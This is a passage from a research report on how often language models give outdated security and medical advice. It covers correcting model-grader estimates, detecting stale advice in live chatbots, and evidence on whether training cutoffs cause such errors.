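Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They apply it to the share of correct answers. For outdated answers it becomes

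true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, flags 12% of answers, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%.

It is easy to see why in a set of 1,000 answers.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 82 | 74 |
| All other answers | 918 | 46 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 |

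The grader misses 8 outdated answers but wrongly flags 46 others, so over a third of its flags are false alarms. When outdated answers are rare, even a small error rate on the other answers can produce a large share of the flags. If the grader flagged only 4% of answers, the formula would give a negative rate, which the evaluator should report as zero with its margin of error.

That margin is wider than for an uncorrected rate because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Suppose the 12% comes from 200 answers, and people labelled 100 outdated answers and 100 that were not outdated to test the grader. The formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend then gives a 95% interval from under 1% to about 15%. Uncertainty about specificity adds far more to the interval's width than uncertainty about sensitivity, so at low rates most of the human labels should go to answers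 that are not outdated.

The correction can make matters worse if the evaluator measures the grader's accuracy on one model and applies the figures to another. Say a second model has a true rate of 6%, but it often mentions the old rule to reject it. The grader wrongly flags some of those answers, which lowers its specificity to 90%, and it flags 14.8% of the model's answers overall. Correcting with the 95% specificity measured on the first model gives 11.5%, so the second model appears worse than the first, whose rate is 8.2%, when it is actually better.

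*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model and 1.38 for the other, where guessing would give 1. Using the same figures for both models led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately on each model, and treating any result with caution when the two add up to little more than 1.

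A grader's average sensitivity can also hide a shared error. The grader might catch nearly all the outdated answers about padlocks but none of those about password changes. If people label enough answers per row, the evaluator can spot this and have people grade that row instead.

### Detection in live use

A company that runs a chatbot can use the change list and the grader to catch outdated advice in four steps, before a customer acts on it.

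1. Extract each recommendation from the answer. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells its extractor to copy every claim exactly, even an implausible one, because a model that paraphrases may silently correct the mistake. Its limit of ten claims per answer would be too low for a long security checklist.
2. Match each recommendation to a row. The matching has to handle negation, since "you don't need to change it every 90 days" shares most of its words with the old rule.
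3. Check the conditions. The user's question may mention a stolen password, an audit or another country, and the row shows whether the old advice still holds there.
4. Send uncertain cases to a person. These include mixed answers, missing details about the user and anything that could cause physical danger.

False alarms are a bigger problem in live use than in a test, because most live recommendations have nothing to do with changed advice. If 1% of 10,000 recommendations are outdated, the grader from the worked example would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 495 others. Only 15% of its flags would be right, so it shouldn't rewrite answers automatically. Flags at the lowest severity level can go into a weekly report for the developer, which leaves reviewers more time for the dangerous ones.

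A recommendation that matches no row counts as unchecked rather than current. Shah and colleagues showed what can happen otherwise by deleting half the replacements from their record, which then listed those old standards as still in force. The graders could also read the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new standards. The table gives the number of outdated citations the graders caught among the 24 whose replacement entries were missing.

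| Grader | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The graders trusted the record over the documents. Changing its wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help them catch the outdated advice they had begun to miss. Warning them that the record might omit replacements helped three of the four graders catch most of it again, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had only amended. Every change list has gaps, so the warning belongs in the grader's instructions.

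### Finding changes that are not on the list

The most direct way to find new changes is to save copies of official pages and compare them regularly, and a grader can help with this. Given both documents but no record, the four graders in the same experiment recognised between 31 and 46 of the 48 replaced standards, and GPT-5.5 did best. They also wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 standards that were still in force, always where the two titles were nearly identical. That is accurate enough to produce a shortlist, but a person still has to decide whether each new page replaces the old advice or only adds to it.

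Some pages need checking more often than others. Elbadry and colleagues estimated the chance that a fact had changed as 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the number of past changes per year and *t* is the number of years since the model's cutoff. A crisis line that changed twice in ten years would have an 18% chance of changing within a year. Checking the fifth of their questions with the highest estimates found 49% of the outdated answers. The formula is useless for advice that has never changed, because *r* is then zero and so is the estimated chance of change.

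Another method is to ask an older and a newer model the same questions and read the answers that differ. This can reveal advice that changed between their training cutoffs, provided the newer model has learned the change and applies it. It won't reveal the 90-day rule if both models still recommend it.

Comparing a model's answers from memory with its answers from current sources can reveal older changes as well. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tried both on 115 questions about laws that had changed after the models' cutoffs. From memory, ChatGPT 5.1 scored about 0.2 out of 1 for its reasoning and for applying the right version of the law, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 0.1. The models scored 0.78 to 0.88 with a curated collection of current law and 0.25 to 0.67 with web search, so the evaluator should supply chosen official pages rather than let the model search. When the two answers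 disagree, a person has to read the source, since even official pages can be out of date.

A model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal which of its answers are outdated. In Elbadry and colleagues' tests, methods based on confidence or signs of correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56, where chance is 0.5. Their classifier, which uses the model's internal activations, scored 0.80 to 0.93. Checking the 20% of questions the classifier ranked highest found 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the rule based on past changes.

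These figures are promising for recent changes in who holds an office or owns a company, but they are harder to use for safety advice. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and an outside evaluator can't read a commercial model's activations. The classifier would also probably miss older changes, such as the password rule.

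## How often models give outdated security advice

Four studies since 2023 have asked language models everyday security questions and graded the answers, but none reports how often the answers were outdated. One counted answers with old password advice, but it tested models from 2024 and its count can't be converted into a rate. The two studies from 2026 tested much newer models but didn't separate old advice from other mistakes. Their figures still put some limits on how common outdated advice can be.

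### Refuting misconceptions in 2023

In the earliest study, *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023), Chen, Arunasalam and Celik tested whether models would reject false claims. They gathered 122 public misconceptions from academic papers. Over two days in March 2023, they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard about each one. Every prompt described a user who had heard the claim and wanted to know whether it was true, so the correct answer was always no.

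ChatGPT and Bard both rejected just over 70% of the misconceptions. ChatGPT endorsed 16.4% and Bard endorsed 26.2%, and most of that difference comes from ChatGPT declining to take a position more often.

Chen and colleagues then asked each question four more times and counted an error if the model endorsed the claim in any of its five answers. The error rates rose to 27.0% for ChatGPT and 30.3% for Bard. Some of this rise follows from the counting rule, because a model that endorses a claim one time in ten has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five tries.

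When they replaced the four repeats with four rewordings, the rates rose again, to 33.6% and 39.3%. This second rise is better evidence that wording matters, because both counts use five answers per claim. But it was only 8 more claims for ChatGPT and 11 for Bard, so chance could explain part of it.

Few of these errors are evidence of outdated advice. The list of misconceptions included "Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy", which was once a reasonable rule of thumb, but it also included the claim that every blockchain transaction is anonymous, which no competent source ever taught. Claims about privacy law made up 14 of the 122 misconceptions but 6 of ChatGPT's 20 errors in the first round, and some of those errors depended on legal distinctions such as "explicit" versus "unambiguous" consent.

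Asking whether a claim is true also invites a correction, so the test was easier than one with neutral questions would have been.

About 3% of ChatGPT's answers in the repeated test first agreed with the misconception and then explained why it was false. Chen and colleagues counted these as correct because they judged the whole answer. The finding is useful for grading newer models because a user who read only the first line of such an answer would come away with the false belief.

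### Old password advice in 2024

A study by Prakash and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published at a security conference in 2025, came closer to measuring outdated advice. They collected 858 questions, mostly from the help pages of more than 50 organisations and some from templates, and added 42 rewordings of ten of them. They put all 900 to GPT-4 without web search, and five security researchers spent six months grading the answers against official sources.

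Of the answers, 73% were rated fully accurate, 26% partly accurate and 1% inaccurate. Only 415 answers (46%) were also complete, relevant and direct. Accuracy was highest on smart devices (89%, from only 19 questions) and lowest on antivirus software (61%). It was 69% on authentication, which includes passwords and made up half the questions.

The researchers then looked for recurring faults. They also graded some answers from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini and found the same faults. The counts below cover all three models.

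| Fault | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old password advice | 65 | GPT recommends "Regular Updates" to a password |
| Reliance on HTTPS | 15 | Llama calls a site with a lock icon "secure and legitimate" |
| Wrong or incomplete menu steps | 169 | Gemini directs a Safari user to a "Preferences" menu item that no longer exists |

The HTTPS answers are the clearest cases of outdated advice. The user who asked Llama how to avoid phishing never mentioned the padlock, but the answer still presented it as a sign that a site is honest.

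The 65 password answers are harder to interpret because they cover two kinds of advice: changing passwords regularly, which matches the old rule, and mixing upper-case letters, lower-case letters, numbers and symbols. Prakash and colleagues count both as outdated, although NIST's rule against requiring a mix applies only to services. Their example of GPT's advice contains both. If some of the other answers recommended only the mix, an evaluator using a change list would count fewer than 65 outdated answers.

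The menu steps are the largest group, and nobody knows how many are outdated. Safari used to have a "Preferences" item, so that answer was once right. But the researchers suspect that models also invented steps or borrowed them from a similar product, and some of the 169 answers left out a platform. An evaluator could separate these cases by checking archived help pages. A step that appears in an earlier version is outdated, while one that never appeared anywhere is probably invented.

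Product recommendations can become outdated too. When a user asked for a free password manager, GPT suggested LastPass among others, although Prakash and colleagues say that recent breaches had made it a poor recommendation. GPT also gave email addresses in six answers, and none of the addresses worked. They might once have been real, but Prakash and colleagues don't say whether they were.

### Why the 2024 counts are not rates

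Dividing 65 by the number of answers would not give a valid rate, because the researchers chose the three models' questions differently. They graded GPT on every question, but they graded Llama and Gemini only on questions that GPT had answered imperfectly. They wanted to see whether GPT's faults also occurred in the other two models, and they give no accuracy figures for those models because the comparison would be misleading.

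A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose Llama would give outdated advice on 90 of the 900 questions, or 10%. The researchers grade it only on 172 questions that GPT got wrong, and because models tend to fail on the same questions, these include 50 of the 90. Llama's rate then appears to be 29% (50 out of 172). The method exaggerates the rate and misses the other 40 bad answers.

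The total number of graded answers is also uncertain. The paper gives 1,244 for all three models, which leaves 344 for Llama and Gemini combined. That matches two answers to each of 172 questions, but elsewhere the paper gives 304 for those two models.

The published counts show only that password answers made up somewhere between almost none and 7% of GPT's 900 answers. The share would be 7% if all 65 had come from GPT, and close to zero if nearly all had come from the other two models.

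Even the 7% could understate the problem, because many of the questions didn't call for advice about changing passwords. Someone who asks how to install a password manager, for example, wants installation steps. If only 150 of the 900 questions were about choosing or keeping a password, 65 bad answers would be 43% of them. Readers could calculate the rate of outdated password advice only if the study reported the number of such questions.

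We also can't treat the 27% of GPT answers that were not fully accurate as outdated. Of these 246 answers, at most 80 could have contained the password or HTTPS fault. At least 166, about two-thirds, must have had some other problem, although old menu steps may explain some of those.

Prakash and colleagues asked each question only once, after repeating seven questions five times and finding the answers mostly similar. This check suggests that the general content of an answer is stable between runs. Evaluators of outdated advice also need to know how often a single line about password changes appears in some runs but not others, and the check is too small to show that.

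### Eighteen models on HelpBench

By 2026 researchers were using model graders, which let them test far more answers. In June 2026 Meiklejohn and colleagues published results for 18 models on *HelpBench*, with 50 questions on each of nine topics. Each model answered all 450 questions five times, for a total of 40,500 answers across the 18 models.

The average score was 82%, and GPT 5.0 did best, with 87%. Across all models, scams were the easiest topic, at 88%, and moderation tools, such as reporting or removing a post, were the hardest, at 77%. But 14% of answers were very bad, scoring below 65%. That share was 7% for GPT 5.0 and 36% for Qwen 3, an older open model from Alibaba.

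Each question has its own checklist, which gives points for including useful facts, avoiding false or harmful statements, and delivering the advice well, such as by putting the important information first and not listing too many tasks. An 82% average therefore doesn't mean that 82% of the advice was right.

In the paper's worked example, a wrong answer earned 24 of 43 points, or 56%. The user had a complicated method for destroying sensitive files and asked whether all of it was necessary. The model called the method "thorough", even though it left recoverable copies outside the encrypted vault. Ten of the 24 points were for avoiding delivery faults such as slang or unnecessary tasks.

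A single outdated sentence in an otherwise good answer would lower the score much less. If a checklist worth 43 points deducted 3 for recommending regular password changes, an otherwise perfect answer would still score 93%. If the checklist didn't mention password changes, the sentence wouldn't affect the score. Models can therefore average high scores on this test and still give a good deal of outdated advice.

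The most relevant figure is the rate at which answers made the false or harmful statements listed in the checklists, which ranged from 7% to 13% across models. Outdated advice is one possible source of these statements, along with invented features and misjudged risks. The table compares older and newer versions within each model family.

| Older and newer version | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.0 and 5.3 | 7% | 7% |
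| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 9% | 8% |
| GLM 4.6 and 5.1 | 9% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 and 3.2 | 11% | 11% |
| Grok 4 and 4.20 | 9% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 and 3.6 Plus | 12% | 7% |

These results give little reason to expect that a model's next version will fix bad security advice. Most newer versions were barely better, and Grok got worse. Overall scores also changed little, falling by at most 3 points or rising by at most 2 in every family except Qwen, which gained 16. Much of Qwen's gain probably came from better delivery, since its rate of delivery faults fell from 86% to 34%, while its coverage of useful facts rose only from 83% to 88%.

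The choice of questions may also have made the test easier for models with outdated knowledge. The researchers left out posts about obsolete technologies as well as the version-specific questions. Excluding them made sense for a benchmark meant to last, but it removed many of the questions where old menu steps would have appeared.

Meiklejohn and colleagues released the questions and checklists, so an evaluator could use them to better estimate how often models give outdated answers, without writing a new test. The full set covers passwords, two-factor authentication and HTTPS, so it probably contains some criteria relevant to outdated advice about passwords, padlocks or text-message codes. The checklists printed in the paper don't address these topics, since they concern the anonymity network Tor and the file vault.

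The evaluator would search the checklists for criteria that penalize outdated advice, such as calling a site safe because it uses HTTPS. The model grader returns a yes or no for each criterion, so the evaluator could count the "yes" verdicts on those criteria alone. The result would cover only the outdated advice that the checklist writers thought to include, but it would still be more informative about outdated advice than the 82%.

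### Questions from real conversations

Kim and colleagues selected 270 requests for security or privacy advice from WildChat, 30 in each of nine categories. Five models answered each request ten times, and three model graders scored every answer from 1 to 10 against a checklist. The table gives the share of requests on which each model averaged at least 7, defined on the scale as good but improvable.

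| Model | Questions answered well |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94% |
| Claude 4.7 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 47% |

The gap between the top and bottom models exists partly because the three commercial models had web search and a reasoning mode switched on, while the two open ones had neither. Llama 4 might have done better with search, so its 47% is a poor guide to how a service that runs it with search would perform. Likewise, the commercial models' figures don't show how well they answer without search.

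Averaging can also hide an occasional bad answer. If a model scores 8 on nine runs and 2 on the tenth, its average is 7.4 and the question counts as answered well, even though one user in ten would get very poor advice. Averaging could hide old password advice in the same way if a model gives it in only some of its answers.

The study measured consistency separately from quality, by checking whether the key sentences in different answers to the same question supported each other. Llama 4 had the lowest quality of the five models but was the most consistent, giving consistent answers to 97% of questions.

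Even answers with good scores could contradict each other. Kim and colleagues report that Claude 4.7 gave two answers on whether HTTPS makes a site safe, both scoring at least 9. The first, which is closer to the truth, was that HTTPS guarantees encryption and also confirms that the site holds a valid certificate for its domain. The second was that HTTPS guarantees only encryption.

Both replies printed in the paper correct the user's belief in the padlock, so this contradiction isn't a case of outdated advice. According to an appendix, the pair came from outside the formal test set, so it doesn't provide a rate.

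Some checklist items concern outdated advice. For a question about a deceptive PayPal address, graders had to check that the answer avoided misleading claims, including the claim that a padlock proves a site is legitimate. Because that item covers several possible errors, an evaluator couldn't tell from a "no" which one the model had made. The published scores also combine the item with the rest of the checklist.

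Kim and colleagues read a sample of the worst answers and found that factual errors were the most common problem. Their examples look more like ignorance or misreading than old advice. Llama 4 wrongly claimed that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically, and in another answer it mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline. A few examples don't show how common each cause is, but they are a good reason not to attribute every low score to outdated knowledge.

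### Outdated choices in generated code

A model can also put outdated code into a program, and the person who asked for the program may never notice. Most programs use libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. Each release of a library has a version number and a date, and public databases list the versions with known security flaws. Maintainers also mark some functions as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using them even though they still work. Software can check all of this automatically, so it is easier to test whether code is outdated than whether written advice is.

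*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes several ways such choices cause harm. Generated code may use a package that its owner no longer maintains. The package can usually still be downloaded, so the program works normally, but nobody will fix flaws found later. In a worse case, a component has moved and someone else can claim its old address. An attacker who does so can supply malicious code to every program that still points there.

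*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), a study of the library versions that models specify, distinguishes between writing code that works with a version the user has named and choosing a secure and compatible version. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested the first ability, so a model could do well on them and still pick a version with a known flaw when the user hadn't named one.

The same paper summarises earlier experiments on outdated code. Wang and colleagues found that models completing code recommended deprecated functions even when newer versions offered safer alternatives. Wu and colleagues found that generated code often failed to run when the user's software differed from the software it was written for. Programmers can spot this second problem because they see an error message. An old function or version that still runs gives no such warning, so a test that only checks whether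 the program works will miss it.

To measure how often a model chooses outdated libraries, an evaluator can ask it for programs without naming any versions, extract each library and version from the code, and check them for known flaws. The evaluator also needs the date each flaw became public, because the model's training data could only have covered flaws published before its cutoff. Suppose 30 of 200 programs include a version with a known flaw, and the flaw became public before the cutoff in 20 of them and after it in 10. Then 10% of the programs have a flaw that could have been in the training data. The other 5% still put users at risk, but only a search or a separate security check could have prevented that.

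The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to count a program that names a library without a version. Many installation tools fetch the newest release when no version is given, so leaving it out may be safer than naming an old one. Counting the omission as an error would penalise a model for leaving the choice to a tool with more recent information.

Weak algorithms, like old advice, need a note about context. MD5, a method from the early 1990s for computing a short fingerprint of a file, is a bad way to store passwords but still works for detecting accidental damage to a download. A program that searches code for the name "MD5" would flag both uses. Deprecated functions also need context, because maintainers sometimes replace a function just to give it a tidier name. Deprecated functions, versions with known flaws and weak algorithms are best reported as separate rates, apart from the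 rate for spoken or written advice.

### What the figures allow one to say about current models

The headline figures from the four studies of everyday advice look like a story of steady improvement, but they measure different things.

| Study | Models | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT and Bard, 2023 | 16% and 26% | Misconceptions endorsed when asked once |
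| Prakash and colleagues | GPT-4 | 73% | Answers rated fully accurate |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 18 models | 82% | Average share of checklist points, including delivery |
| Kim and colleagues | Five models | 47% to 98% | Questions with an average score of at least 7 out of 10 |

The rise from 73% to 98% doesn't show that outdated advice has declined, because GPT-4 and GPT 5.5 answered different questions and only GPT 5.5 had search. GPT 5.5 is very probably better at security questions than GPT-4 was, but to find out how much outdated advice has declined, someone would have to ask both models the same questions and grade the answers by the same rules.

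With search switched on, the leading commercial models of spring 2026 seem to have usually given good answers to real security questions. They could hardly have scored so well if seriously outdated advice had dominated their answers and the checklists had covered it. But the scores are much weaker evidence that the models avoided brief outdated recommendations, such as changing passwords regularly, because an answer might lose only one point for these, or none.

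The samples are also too small to show that a model rarely gives outdated advice on any particular subject. In the WildChat study, 30 of the 270 questions were about accounts and authentication. If a model had given no outdated advice on those 30, the Wilson interval for its true rate would still extend to 11%. Only some of the 30 would have been about password changes, so the upper limit for that topic would be higher. Neither 2026 study tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

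We still lack a figure for how often current models give old advice in answer to a neutral question. Two questions from Prakash and colleagues are well suited to measuring this: "What makes for a secure password?" and "How can I avoid phishing?" Neither mentions the old rule, and both drew outdated answers in 2024. An evaluator could ask current models these and similar questions ten times each, with and without search, and grade only the password and padlock rows. That would take far less work than grading 900 complete answers. Medical researchers have already measured rates of this kind, using guidelines whose dates of change are known.

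## Whether the training cutoff causes the errors

A model may give outdated advice because the advice changed after its training cutoff. This can't explain errors about the password rule, which changed long before current models' cutoffs, but it could explain many others. Developers need to know how many, because retraining on newer data would fix those errors but might not fix the rest.

If the training cutoff causes the errors, a model should do well on changes made before it and much worse on changes made after it. Testing this takes hundreds of changes with known dates, and consumer security advice has too few. Official revisions are few, and warning signs become less reliable gradually, with no specific date. Medicine allows a better test because professional societies publish guidelines in dated versions. A researcher can compare two versions and write a question about each recommendation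 that differs. The resulting error rates apply only to medicine, but errors may well depend on dates in a similar way for security advice.

### A COVID-19 guideline before and after

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* provides the clearest evidence for a sharp cutoff effect. The researchers compared the 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline, automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions about treatment advice that had changed, and gave every model the same prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored over 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose cutoffs fell before June 2023, did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from newer training data, not just larger models.

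The results fit the explanation that the training cutoff causes the errors, but they would look much the same if ability were the cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B had older designs as well as older training data, and Llama 3.3 70B is more than five times the size of Llama 2 13B. To separate the two explanations, the test would have needed a strong model with old data or a weak model with new data. Control questions about advice that stayed the same from 2021 to 2023 would also have helped.

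A sharper test could sort the questions by the guideline version in which each change first appeared. The guideline went from version 5 to version 11 in 22 months, so some of the advice presumably changed well before June 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, so if the cutoff is the cause, Llama 2 should do well on changes from early 2022 and badly on changes from 2023. Because this test involves only one model, differences in ability between models wouldn't affect the result.

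COVID-19 is also unusual in how quickly new advice spread, because hospitals, governments and newspapers wrote about its treatment constantly in those years. A revised guideline on a rare kidney disease gets far less attention, so a model might take much longer to learn it.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) reports the same pattern on the same 363 questions, so it isn't independent confirmation.

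*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases, written so that the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines called for different treatment. The test took place only days after the 2024 guideline came out, so GPT-4 had almost certainly not seen it in training. Seven physicians assessed the answers. Without access to the new guideline, GPT-4's recommendations were 51% consistent with it.

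A model can pick up new advice before its official date, because guideline committees rely on trials that are already public and specialists often argue for a change long before an authority adopts it. If a model could learn new advice only from the guideline that announces it, the 51% should have been close to zero, though five cases are too few to take that figure literally.

### Gradual decline across many guidelines

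A larger test covered many diseases and found no sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, searched an open archive of medical papers for guidelines that the issuing organisation had later revised. They used language models to find what had changed and write 721 questions, called TempoMed-Bench. Each question offers the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible but wrong options, and "I don't know". Fourteen models answered from memory, with the options in three different orders.

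Guan and colleagues then grouped the results by the year of the current guideline, from 2008 to 2026. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. The researchers suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training data, while well-established ones have had years to gather citations.

The lack of a visible drop at the cutoff is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 721 questions were spread evenly over 19 years, there would be only about 38 a year, and at 70% accuracy each year's result would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A real fall of 10 points at the cutoff could easily go undetected. The overall slope is more reliable because it uses all the questions, but it may also reflect newer revisions being subtler and therefore harder to answer.

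The wrong answers say more about outdated advice than the slope does. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Current advice | Old advice | Two unrelated options together | "I don't know" or no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 23% | 19% | under 1% |

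How often a model chooses the unrelated options gives an estimate of how often it guesses. If GPT-5 had only been guessing, it would have chosen the old advice in about 1.5% of answers, but it did so in 15%, so nearly all of those errors reflect a preference for the old guideline. Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model, chose the old advice in 23% of answers, but guessing could account for more than 9 of those percentage points. Subtracting the guesses leaves about 13 or 14 points for each model. GPT-5 chose unrelated options far less often than Gemma did, but seems to have had just as strong a preference for old advice.

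The old advice may be more believable than the unrelated options, though, because experts once endorsed it, while a language model invented the unrelated options. The pattern also isn't universal. The same subtraction gives about 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7 for GPT-4o, which chose "I don't know" for over a third of the questions.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether the models knew which advice belonged to which year. When a question asked about the older guideline and named its year, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of the accuracy on the current guideline, so the models had usually learned the new advice better than the old. The researchers also asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each recommendation was correct in that year. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time for fewer than 4% of the guidelines. A model that misdates advice in this way can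 give old advice whatever its training cutoff.

### Changed verdicts in medical reviews

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses two sets of questions based on reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials and updates its conclusions as new trials appear. The first set, MedRevQA, contains questions made from 16,501 reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. Each question has a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The second set, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed in a later review.

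Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory, and between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the old verdict. Choosing at random among three verdicts would match the old one about 33% of the time, though Vladika and colleagues describe the results as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge.

A model's tendency to favor one verdict could produce much of the rest. Many verdicts changed from "not enough information" to a definite answer, so a model that always answered "not enough information" would match the old verdict on 46% of questions and the new one on 31%. A model that always answered "supported" would match the old verdict on 30% and the new one on 43%, so it would appear up to date even if it had no medical knowledge.

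The models' scores against the newest verdicts were also close to chance. Vladika and colleagues used F1, which combines how many of a model's verdicts are right with how many of the correct verdicts it finds. Averaged over the three possible verdicts, the models scored 26 to 35 out of 100, and random guessing would score about 33. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts, but mostly by less than 3 points. These figures can't show how much of the error came from memory of old reviews.

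Some individual answers are better evidence. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a serious bowel disease, Mistral 24B said they do and cited a 2014 Cochrane review, but a 2023 update had found the evidence insufficient. Because the model cited its source, the error can be traced to the old review. Vladika and colleagues found similarly old references in many of the answers they read.

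Llama 3.3 rejected routine malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease, and the paper also counts this answer as outdated. But the answer matches neither the old verdict, "not enough information", nor the new one, "supported". A grader using a change list would call it an unrelated error.

On the full set of 16,501 questions, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before it. The models' training cutoffs were in 2023, so, as Vladika and colleagues point out, the cutoffs could explain low scores for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2017.

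To find the cause, they searched OLMo 2's public training data for the title of each review. All the reviews were in the data, but the average number of matches fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. So OLMo 2 was probably trained on the newer conclusions too, but saw fewer mentions of them. This fits the general tendency for old text to outnumber its corrections.

But OLMo 2 doesn't show the expected preference for the old verdicts. It scored slightly higher against the new verdicts than the old ones (33 against 29) and matched the old verdicts less often than any other model. Because the scores are so close to chance, this is only weak evidence against the explanation. Still, the count of old reviews shows only what was in the training data and doesn't yet explain the model's answers.

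### Settled and recent reversals

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested twelve models on two groups of reversals in medical advice and compared each model's results between the groups. The 33 settled reversals happened years before the models' training, while the 87 recent ones happened close to its end or after it. The models answered in their own words, without any documents, and a model grader checked whether each answer gave the current advice.

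| Model | Settled reversals | Recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 90% |

All twelve models did worse on the recent reversals, and the difference was statistically significant for ten of them. The near-perfect scores on settled reversals show that models can learn to replace old advice that doctors followed for years. Still, 33 right answers out of 33 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. Models can also miss a reversal that is years old, since they were still recommending regular password changes in 2024.

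These results show that models lag behind recent changes, but they don't isolate the effect of the training cutoff. The recent group mixes changes from before and after the end of training. Ahmed and colleagues also note that the two groups contain different questions, so the recent ones may be harder.

A model's ability could also matter. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, yet the 70B version scored 10 points higher on recent reversals. The larger Qwen model scored 9 points higher than the smaller one. With 87 questions, either difference could be chance, but together they suggest that a larger model learns more from training data covering the same period. This weakens the conclusion from the COVID-19 questions, where the newer models were also larger.

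### Why some drops are sharp and others gradual

Outside medicine, sharp drops in accuracy are easy to find. In *FutureBench*, models with no documents to consult correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of questions about events after their cutoffs. *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable events around the world, found a clear fall in accuracy for events from 2023 to 2025, the period in which the models' training data ended.

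The most detailed evidence on current models comes from questions about financial facts. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, on matters such as interest rate decisions and share prices. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37% for January 2025 and 27% for February, where guessing would give 25%. Anthropic also gives February 2025 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy declined more slowly, from October 2025 to June 2026.

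An interest rate decision becomes public on a particular day, and no earlier text contains it. Medical advice usually changes after years of trials and debate, and then takes more years to reach textbooks and patient leaflets. So a model can learn some new medical advice before it becomes official and miss other advice that has been official for several years.

This suggests a way to reconcile the medical results. A model may start giving new advice only once enough text about it has built up before the cutoff, so the amount of coverage would matter as well as the date of the change. Suppose a model needs 500 pages on a change before it reliably gives the new advice. If people publish 10,000 pages a month about a new COVID-19 treatment, that takes less than two days, but it takes more than four years if they publish 10 pages a month about a revised kidney guideline. Accuracy across a mix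 of well-covered and obscure changes would then decline gradually as the changes got closer to the cutoff.

None of these studies tested this hypothesis. A real model also wouldn't have a fixed threshold, and the number of pages it needed would probably depend on how many old pages contradicted them. Someone could test the idea with a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2. For each change, they could count the passages giving the old and the new advice, then check whether the model's accuracy follows those counts more closely than the dates.

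If the hypothesis is right, the most persistent errors on a security change list will involve the least-publicized changes. NIST's rule against approving a login by confirming that two codes match has had much less publicity than its password rules. A model could keep recommending the old method through several new cutoffs, all well after the change.

### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

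An evaluator can estimate the effect of the cutoff by testing an older and a newer model from the same family on the same questions. The questions should include advice that changed before both cutoffs and advice that changed between them.

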